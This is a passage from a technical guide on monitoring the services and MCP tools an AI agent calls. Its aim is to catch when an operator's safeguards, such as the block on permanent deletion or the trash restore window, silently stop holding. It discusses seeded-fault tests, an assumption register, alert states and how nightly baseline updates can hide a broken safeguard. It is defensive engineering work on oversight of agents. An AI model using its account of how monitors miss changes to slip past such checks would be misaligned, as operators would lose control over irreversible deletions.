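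Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira (2026), in *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts*, tested something closer to the file store. Their tool works out sequences of calls from a formal model of a service and checks the results against executable contracts, rules about what must be true before and after each call. The team tested it on a small tournament-management service with three faults:

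- Deleting a player reported success but left the player in place.
- Deleting a tournament removed a random one.
- Deleting a player's enrolment left the player on the tournament's list.

The team planted the first two and came across the third during early testing. The tool detected all three, even with its smallest set of calls, and reported no errors or warnings on the service without the faults. The enrolment fault produced the same HTTP response as a correct deletion, so only a later read could reveal it.

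The contracts came mostly from general rules for creating, reading and deleting records, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the faults in their study mainly suit contracts of this kind. Adding handwritten rules to the contracts did not help them detect more faults, but a rule specific to one service, such as a 30-day restore window, might. A tester should count changes rather than alerts, because the same three faults produced 5 errors in the study's smallest test and 459 in a larger one.

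The samples are also tiny. If the faults had been a random sample of everything that could go wrong, catching seven out of seven would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 35% at 95% confidence, and catching three out of three with a rate of up to 63%. For the invented example above, with one miss in eight, the limit would be 47%. Even these limits are too low, because the testers chose the faults.

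A test with a wider range of faults produced worse results. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes 16 faults introduced one at a time into banking software. The test suite detected ten, all of kinds its checks were written to catch. The six it missed included three that changed how the software handled each request and one that changed the business logic. One check confirmed that every filter a module declared was working, so a module that stopped declaring its filter still passed. A safeguard monitor can fail in the same way if it tests each operation on the approval list but never checks for operations missing from the list. According to the paper, these counts describe this set of faults, not the chance of detecting a future one.

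The tests of ProbeID, the replay system for MCP tools, show how much the choice of changes matters. Chen and colleagues altered ten of 77 tools and repeatedly drew random stored requests for each tool. At least some stored requests could expose the change in eight of the altered tools, but none could in the other two, the matrix and unit-conversion tools described earlier.

| Requests per check | Miss rate for the eight exposed tools | Miss rate for all ten altered tools |
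|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 32% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 64 | 0% | 20% |

These figures are for exact comparison, which raised no false alarms on the 67 unaltered tools. A tester who introduced only changes that the stored requests could reach would find that the monitor missed nothing at 64 requests. With all ten tools included, the miss rate stays at 20% no matter how many requests the monitor sends.

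A monitor can also look better if its owner adjusts it after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues disclose that they added a sharper rule after they knew the outcome. It needed 32 requests instead of 64 to stop every exposed replacement in the same data. For a separate test on 38 tools, they fixed the rules and the types of alteration before drawing new requests. An operator can do the same by setting the alert thresholds in advance and asking a colleague who didn't build the monitors to choose the changes.

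### Where realistic changes come from

Monitors do not always score well when tested on introduced changes. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies, mostly about software libraries. One method it covers is regression testing, which runs a program's existing tests against a new version of a library. The reported detection rates vary widely.

| Changes used in the test | Share that regression tests detected |
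|---|---|
| Documented breaking changes in JavaScript packages | 81% |
| Faults introduced into libraries that Java programs use directly | 47% |
| Faults introduced into libraries that those libraries use | 35% |
| Behavioural changes introduced in another Java study | 89% |

The detection rate for documented changes was higher than for the faults in two of the rows but lower than for the faults in the last row. The choice of changes is probably a large part of the explanation, but the studies also differ in language and method. In the study with the lowest rates, the tests covered only 58% of calls to direct libraries and 21% of calls to indirect ones, so many faults were in places the tests didn't reach. Documented changes have the opposite bias, because somebody has to notice a change before writing it down. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the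 changes used to measure it.

Real release histories are a good source of changes to test. The review cites a study of 296 behavioural incompatibilities. Few were documented, but 90.2% came with a change to the library's own tests. If an MCP server is open source, the operator can compare its tests between releases to find behaviour changes, including unannounced ones, and reproduce them in the stand-in. For a closed service, the operator can start with old release notes and the change patterns that Liu and colleagues found in published servers.

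*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) used a blind test to check whether introduced defects look artificial. Expert reviewers tried to distinguish 12 introduced defects from 12 natural ones, which were reconstructed from the code just before a documented fix. The paper reports that the introduced defects had no obvious artificial features. An operator could similarly ask a colleague to distinguish invented API changes from real ones. Even invented changes that look real may not be representative, since a set of twenty plausible renamed fields would not test whether a monitor catches changed defaults.

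### Evidence from working deployments

None of the studies above follows an operator whose monitoring prevented or missed a safeguard failure in production. Kim and Kang recorded effects on local stand-ins, and Ahn and Kim leave tests with real deployment logs to later work. The eleven weeks of replays by Chen and colleagues involved no safeguard, and the team lists production scale as untested. The case for these monitors therefore rests on how they work and on controlled experiments.

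The closest evidence from a running system comes from a monitor that Bharti operates, a scanner that uses a language model to judge server descriptions in the MCP registry and publishes the verdicts. Its records from 30 May to 28 July 2026 showed that its copy of the registry sometimes lagged behind the live one, so a verdict could already be wrong when the scanner issued it. Bharti made three changes to the production system as a result. The scanner does not protect any agent's actions, and Bharti does not count this observation among the paper's main findings because the underlying records are unpublished.

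The same fault could affect the file store's monitors if they read the API description or tool list from a cache. An operator can add this fault to the seeded tests by freezing the monitor's cached copy for a day while the stand-in introduces a change. If the monitor reports that nothing has changed, it needs a separate alert for stale input.

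## Linking an alert to a safeguard assumption and choosing the response

An alert from one of these monitors usually identifies a technical change, such as a new default for `permanent` or a test folder that has vanished from the trash. The recipient needs to know which safeguard the change may have weakened and whether the agent may keep deleting folders. An operator can prepare most of the answer in advance by writing down each safeguard assumption, the parts of the service it depends on, and the response if the assumption fails.

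### The assumption register

An assumption register is a table with one row per safeguard assumption. Here are three rows for the file store, printed as columns to fit the page.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Rule that blocks `permanent=true` | Approval list | Fortnightly review of deletions |
| Exact statement | A `delete_folder` call without `permanent=true` leaves the folder in the trash | The list names every operation with which the agent can destroy or expose files | Staff can restore a folder for at least 15 days after the agent deletes it |
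| Operations and fields | All request fields of `delete_folder` | The set of operations, their scopes, the agent's role | `delete_folder`, `restore_folder`, `list_trash`, `purge_trash` |
| Monitor | Pin at every fetch, test deletion every 15 minutes | Pin at every fetch, purge attempt every 15 minutes | Restore date every 15 minutes, restore of a 15-day-old folder daily |
| Last tested | 1 October 2026, version 4.2 | 1 October 2026, version 4.2 | 1 October 2026, version 4.2 |
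| Owner | An engineer on the agent team | A security engineer | The head of file administration |
| Action on failure | Block `delete_folder` | Withhold unlisted tools and hold every write for approval | Block `delete_folder` and review recent deletions, oldest first |

A full register would also have rows for what operators tend not to write down, such as the assumption that every call passes through the host.

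A3 is worded as "at least 15 days", although the provider promises 30. This follows a test from assumption-based planning, a method the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, count an assumption as important if negating it would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. The operator would change nothing if the window shrank from 30 days to 29, but the fortnightly review would no longer work if it fell below 15. An assumption in the register should state only what the safeguard needs, because a monitor that checks for more will raise alerts about harmless changes.

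Most of the other entries come from *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015). A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Leveson ties each indicator to an assumption behind a system's safety, and records how and when someone will check the assumption and what they will do if it no longer holds. The register should include the response from the start because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news, and planning ahead makes that harder.

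The version matters because a test result describes only the software tested. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to link monitoring data to the configuration it came from. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, would add to each row a deadline for the response and the person with authority to declare the problem resolved.

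Leveson suggests giving responsibility for monitoring and action to people outside the project, because project managers have conflicting goals. An engineer whose bonus depends on how many folders the agent clears would therefore be a poor owner for A1. For a similar reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that drift detection run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. That advice mainly concerns drift in the agent, but it applies equally well to drift in a service, because agents often miss wrong values.

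### From a changed field to the affected rows

Schema comparison and pinning both report where a change occurred, so a short program can look up the rows that depend on that place.

```python
from fnmatch import fnmatch

ROWS = {
    "A1": ["delete_folder.request.*"],
    "A2": ["*.scopes"],
    "A3": ["delete_folder.*", "restore_folder.*",
           "list_trash.*", "purge_trash.*"],
}
KNOWN = {"delete_folder", "share_folder", "restore_folder",
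         "list_trash", "purge_trash", "search_files"}

def affected(change):
    if change.split(".")[0] not in KNOWN:
        return ["UNKNOWN"]
    return [row for row, patterns in ROWS.items()
            if any(fnmatch(change, p) for p in patterns)]
```

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `delete_folder.request.permanent.default` | A1, A3 |
| `delete_folder.request.mode` | A1, A3 |
| `purge_trash.scopes` | A2, A3 |
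| `search_files.request.sort` | no rows |
| `batch_delete` | UNKNOWN |
| `servers.url` | UNKNOWN |

The check against `KNOWN` catches new operations. Without it, `batch_delete` would match no pattern and would be treated like a harmless change, such as a new sorting option. The host should withhold an unknown operation until the owner of A2 has decided whether it can destroy or expose files. The owner then adds it to `KNOWN` and, if necessary, to the approval list and the relevant rows. A new server address gets the same treatment, because `servers` isn't the name of an operation.

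If a change to a known operation matches no row, it can go into a weekly list. Somebody should still skim the list, because an operation may become dangerous later. Suppose `search_files` gains an option to remove duplicates from the results, which the service does by deleting the files. No row mentions `search_files`, so the program returns nothing.

Alerts from contract tests, replays and synthetic transactions often contain no field name. When a test folder vanishes, the prober can report only which step failed. Each step should therefore have the labels of the rows it tests. In the synthetic transaction described earlier, the step that looks for the deleted folder in the trash would have labels A1 and A3, and the purge attempt would have A2 and A3.

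### What planning and safety engineering add

In planning terms, a monitor is a signpost, an event or threshold that shows an assumption is weakening. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, pairs signposts with two kinds of preparation. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action limits the damage if it fails. A host shapes A1 by writing `permanent=false` into every deletion. An operator hedges against the failure of both A1 and A3 by copying each folder to separate storage before the agent deletes it. The hedge uses extra storage, but it works even when every monitor misses the change.

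Dewar focuses on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable. Leveson judges vulnerability only by whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She avoids probabilities because engineers have often dismissed a hazard as too unlikely and then seen it cause an accident. Her approach suits the file store because nobody has good figures for how often a provider changes a default. By this standard, almost any behaviour that a provider can change with a setting is vulnerable, so the most frequent checks have to go to the rows where a failure would do the most damage.

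Safety engineers organise such assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and ties the result to one claim in the argument. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within limits. For example, 15 successful test deletions show that those 15 folders reached the trash, but they don't prove A1, which covers every folder.

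Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators of how well the other indicators work. One records every loss that occurred without a prior alert from a lower-level indicator. For the file store, whenever staff find a folder they can't restore, someone checks whether any row in the register had raised an alert beforehand. If none had, the register lacks a row, a dependency or an adequate monitor.

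A safety case goes out of date as the system changes unless someone updates it. Cârlan and others have proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which developers revise as new evidence comes in. Such a case would link the assumptions in the register to the decisions that depend on them. If A3 turns out to be false, the operator has to fix a safeguard and also reconsider whether to let an agent delete folders at all, because that decision relied on the safeguard.

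The evidence for these methods is thin. Leveson describes her own experience as anecdotal. She reports a trial of a related method at a drinking-water plant, where it produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and the managers adopted 14. The trial shows that a structured search finds signs people had overlooked, but not that it prevents accidents. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count. There appear to be no tests of these methods on the tools AI agents use. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agent systems, finds that most work on monitoring specifies local safeguards without connecting requirements, simulation, live evidence and records that an auditor could use. The register is a sensible way to organise alerts, but nobody has yet measured how much safer it makes an agent.

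### What an alert can mean

Two alerts about the same assumption can require different responses. A failed test deletion and a reworded tool description both concern A1, but only the failed deletion shows that A1 is wrong.

| State of the row | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| False | A test deletion without `permanent` destroys the folder | The host blocks the operation |
| Unverified | The prober has returned no result since this morning | The host requires approval |
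| Retest due | All checks pass, but version 4.3 has replaced 4.2 | The owner repeats the safeguard test by a deadline |

A program can assign these states from the latest results of a row's monitors.

```python
def state(row, checks, live_version, now):
    if any(c.contradicted for c in checks):
        return "false"
    if not checks or any(now - c.last_pass > c.limit for c in checks):
        return "unverified"
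    if live_version != row.tested_version:
        return "retest due"
    return "verified"
```

`contradicted` should stay true until the owner clears it. Otherwise, if a new default has reached 5% of the provider's servers, one run could detect it and block deletions, and the next could miss it and allow them again.

When a monitor stops reporting, its rows become unverified, because silence may mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has crashed. Each monitor must therefore record its successes as well as its failures. If a monitor runs every 15 minutes, a limit of 32 minutes between reports allows one missed run. Leveson's example of what can happen without such a rule is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Maintenance work had disabled the alarm that would have warned the air traffic controller of a conflict. He did not know this, and could have worked differently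 if he had.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that makes a similar distinction for an agent's own actions. When an action violates a safety property, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the action or escalates to a person. When the result is inconclusive, it adds one to a counter. Such a counter for the file store needs a limit, because otherwise a prober with an expired credential could return "no result" for months while the agent kept running.

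Requiring approval is a weak response if the approver sees only the same call as usual. While A1 is unverified, the host should therefore show the approver which assumption is in doubt and release one deletion at a time. The approver checks that the deleted folder is in the trash before allowing the next deletion. This limits the loss to one folder, or to none if the first deletion is of a test folder.

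When a pin doesn't match, a person needs to read the change before anyone can assign a state. Until then, the pinning procedure described earlier withholds the tool. If the developer has only corrected a sentence, the row needs a retest, and the agent can regain access to the tool. If the default of `permanent` is now `true`, the reviewer can mark A1 as false without waiting for a test deletion. A retest also needs a deadline, say two working days, after which the row becomes unverified. Without a deadline, the version in the register falls further behind the live service with every release.

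Blocking can itself cause harm. Ratiu and colleagues describe graded responses for self-driving cars, which range from lowering speeds to shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The file store also has intermediate options. If the restore window falls to 7 days, A3 is false and the host blocks deletions, but staff could then review deletions every three days and let the agent resume under a row that requires a window of only four days. If the clean-up can wait a week, staff don't need to rush that decision.

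### Which alerts should wake someone

Google's monitoring chapter separates alerts into pages, which interrupt a person at once, and tickets and emails, which can wait. A page should be urgent, require a decision that a program couldn't make, and concern a condition that users already notice or soon will.

That last condition doesn't suit safeguards, because users rarely notice when one fails open. The operator can instead ask whether waiting until morning will cause irreversible damage.

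Automatic blocking changes the answer for many alerts. If a test deletion destroys its folder at 2 a.m. and the host blocks `delete_folder` straight away, the agent can do no further damage, and the owner of A1 can investigate at nine. The alert needs to wake someone in three cases:

- The block didn't work, for example because the agent's calls no longer pass through the host.
- The agent has already made affected calls that staff can still reverse. If the provider cuts the restore window to 7 days for folders already in the trash, two of the agent's deletions pass beyond recovery every hour.
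- The block has stopped work that can't wait.

Unverified rows and retests normally become tickets. If the whole file store is down, every monitor stops reporting at once, and the operator should get one alert about the outage instead of one per row. Google uses few rules that suppress alerts in this way because its systems change too often, but it does suppress latency alerts for a data centre that engineers have deliberately emptied of traffic.

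Google warns against alerts that report only that "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of narrowly defined components. That exception should probably also cover the few operations with safeguards. A monitor for A1 might go years without a real alert and still be the most valuable one the operator has, yet Google suggests removing alert rules that engineers rarely exercise, and some of its teams set the limit at once a quarter. Introducing a test change every quarter, as the previous section describes, keeps the monitor's alert rule in use and shows that it still works.

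### How the register affects alert precision

Alert precision depends heavily on how rare harmful changes are. Let *p* be the share of changes that break a safeguard assumption, *d* the share of those that the monitors detect, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose an operator's agents use about 40 services that together make 400 changes a month, and 2% of the changes break a safeguard assumption. That makes 8 harmful changes and 392 harmless ones. Monitors that detect 90% of the harmful changes and raise false alarms for 10% of the harmless ones produce 7.2 real alerts and 39.2 false ones, a precision of about 16%. These figures are invented, like those in the table below.

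Filtering out changes that match no row in the register reduces false alarms. If safeguards cover a tenth of the operations and harmless changes are spread evenly across all operations, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| Monitoring | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Precision | Missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the register | 7.2 | 39.2 | 16% | 0.8 |
| Without the register, perfect detection | 8 | 39.2 | 17% | 0 |
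| With a complete register | 7.2 | 3.9 | 65% | 0.8 |
| With a register that lacks a quarter of the dependencies | 5.4 | 3.9 | 58% | 2.6 |

Perfect detection barely improves precision, because false alarms still make up most of the alerts. At 15 minutes each, the 46 alerts in the first row take nearly 12 hours a month, while the alerts from a complete register take less than three. Keeping people attentive to alerts is probably a larger benefit than the time saved. According to Google, people who get too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. When its Bigtable storage service produced too many alerts, the team spent much of its time searching for the few that mattered and often missed problems that affected users.

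In the last row of the table, a register with missing dependencies lets through more than three times as many harmful changes, but its precision is only seven points lower. An operator who looks only at precision would hardly notice the difference, and the number of alerts would fall slightly. Operators can measure the misses by introducing changes, but only if some of those changes affect fields that the register doesn't list.

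Precision also falls when harmful changes are rarer. If only 0.2% of the 400 changes broke an assumption, precision with a complete register would be about 15%, and there would be fewer than one real alert a month. The owners should expect this and record the outcome of every alert. Otherwise, after a few months with no real alerts, they may decide the monitors are faulty and turn them off.

### The gap between the check and the action

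A row can become false after the host verifies it but before the service carries out the call. The time between the check and the call's execution is longest for calls that wait for approval, like the six in Kim and Kang's comparison of policies.

The six calls were two different requests to the GitHub server, each made three times. One asked for a private repository, and the other did not specify visibility. Both received approval under version 1.4. The team then retired that version, leaving version 1.3, which makes repositories public by default.

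| Policy for waiting calls | Explicit call completed | Call with omitted field completed | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the exact original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Refuse the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Accept the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public | 0 |
| Check the effect of each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Checking each call gives the best result. The experiment covered only two distinct calls, so it shows that the distinction can be made but not how often making it would help.

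The check relies on a reviewed profile of each server's source code. Four profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without adjustment. The other three releases had a different code structure, and the program passed them to a person. An operator without the source code can still use part of this method. When a field changes, the host lets through waiting calls that set the field explicitly and sends back those that omit it. This rule would have separated Kim and Kang's two calls correctly. The rule fails if the service has stopped reading the field, so A1 also needs the test deletion with `permanent=true` from the safeguard's contract.

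Telling the model to fill in every field helps with defaults but does not control which version handles the call. In one of the team's tests, nine of 16 completed calls reached a different version from the one whose definition the model had read.

Under Kim and Kang's rule, later decisions can withdraw a version from a waiting call but never add one. When they approved a compatible version only after the model had written its call, the old call stopped in all three trials, while a newly written call went through. In the file store, approval of a new tool definition should likewise apply only to new calls. The host cancels any waiting calls, and the agent rewrites them using the new definition.

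Even this leaves a short gap between the host's last check and the service's action. Kim and Kang close it with a guard beside the service that confirms the software version and configuration just before the service acts. In their test, they rerouted calls to another version after the host's check, and that version ran in all 20 trials without the guard and in none with it. An outside operator can't install a guard inside a provider's service, so the copy in separate storage remains the better protection for irreversible actions.

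### Accepting new baselines automatically

After an alert, someone has to update the baseline, which is the stored definition, response or version that a monitor compares with the live service. Updating it by hand is tedious, and many test tools can replace all stored responses with one command. An operator might schedule that command to run every night, or ask a coding agent to "fix the failing monitor".

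Suppose the default of `permanent` changes on Tuesday. The prober deletes its test folder, gets `restore_until: null` instead of a date and raises an alert. That night the automatic update job stores `null` as the expected answer, so on Wednesday every check passes and the register shows A1 as verified for version 4.3, even though each deletion destroys a folder.

According to Leveson, the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal turned off the refrigeration unit for its toxic chemical before the 1984 gas leak, and somebody raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. This removed any chance of an early warning that the tank was heating up.

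A job that accepts a new baseline because the usual calls succeed can accept a wrong one. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of code repairs, though they did not test monitor baselines. In *Accepted but Wrong*, their study described earlier, typical inputs let through many wrong repairs that one input aimed at the documented change would catch.

A language model can help write the targeted inputs. Three inputs that a low-cost commercial model wrote from the release note reduced the share of wrong repairs that passed to 7.0%, almost as low as with the researchers' own inputs. The model was worse at judging which inputs mattered. When the team kept only the inputs that the model classified as still requiring the old result, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model often excluded the inputs that revealed the change. Operators should therefore be wary of letting a model decide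 whether a difference is relevant to a safeguard.

The targeted input missed a larger share of the harder cases. It missed 16.8% of the wrong repairs that gave the old result on every typical input. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing among prepared fragments, it missed 48.1% of one commercial model's wrong programs, though that model produced few wrong programs.

A program can safely collect the differences, look up the affected rows and draft a test for each change. The owner then runs the safeguard test, including at least one call that exercises the change, and signs the new baseline with the date and version. The old baseline should stay on file so that a later reviewer can compare the service with the last properly tested version.

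Sometimes there is no acceptable baseline. Chen and colleagues included tasks where none of the available options was a correct repair, and the right outcome was to release nothing. If the file store's provider removes the trash feature, no update to the monitor can make A1 or A3 true again. Both rows stay false, and the host keeps `delete_folder` blocked until the operator has another way to recover a folder.
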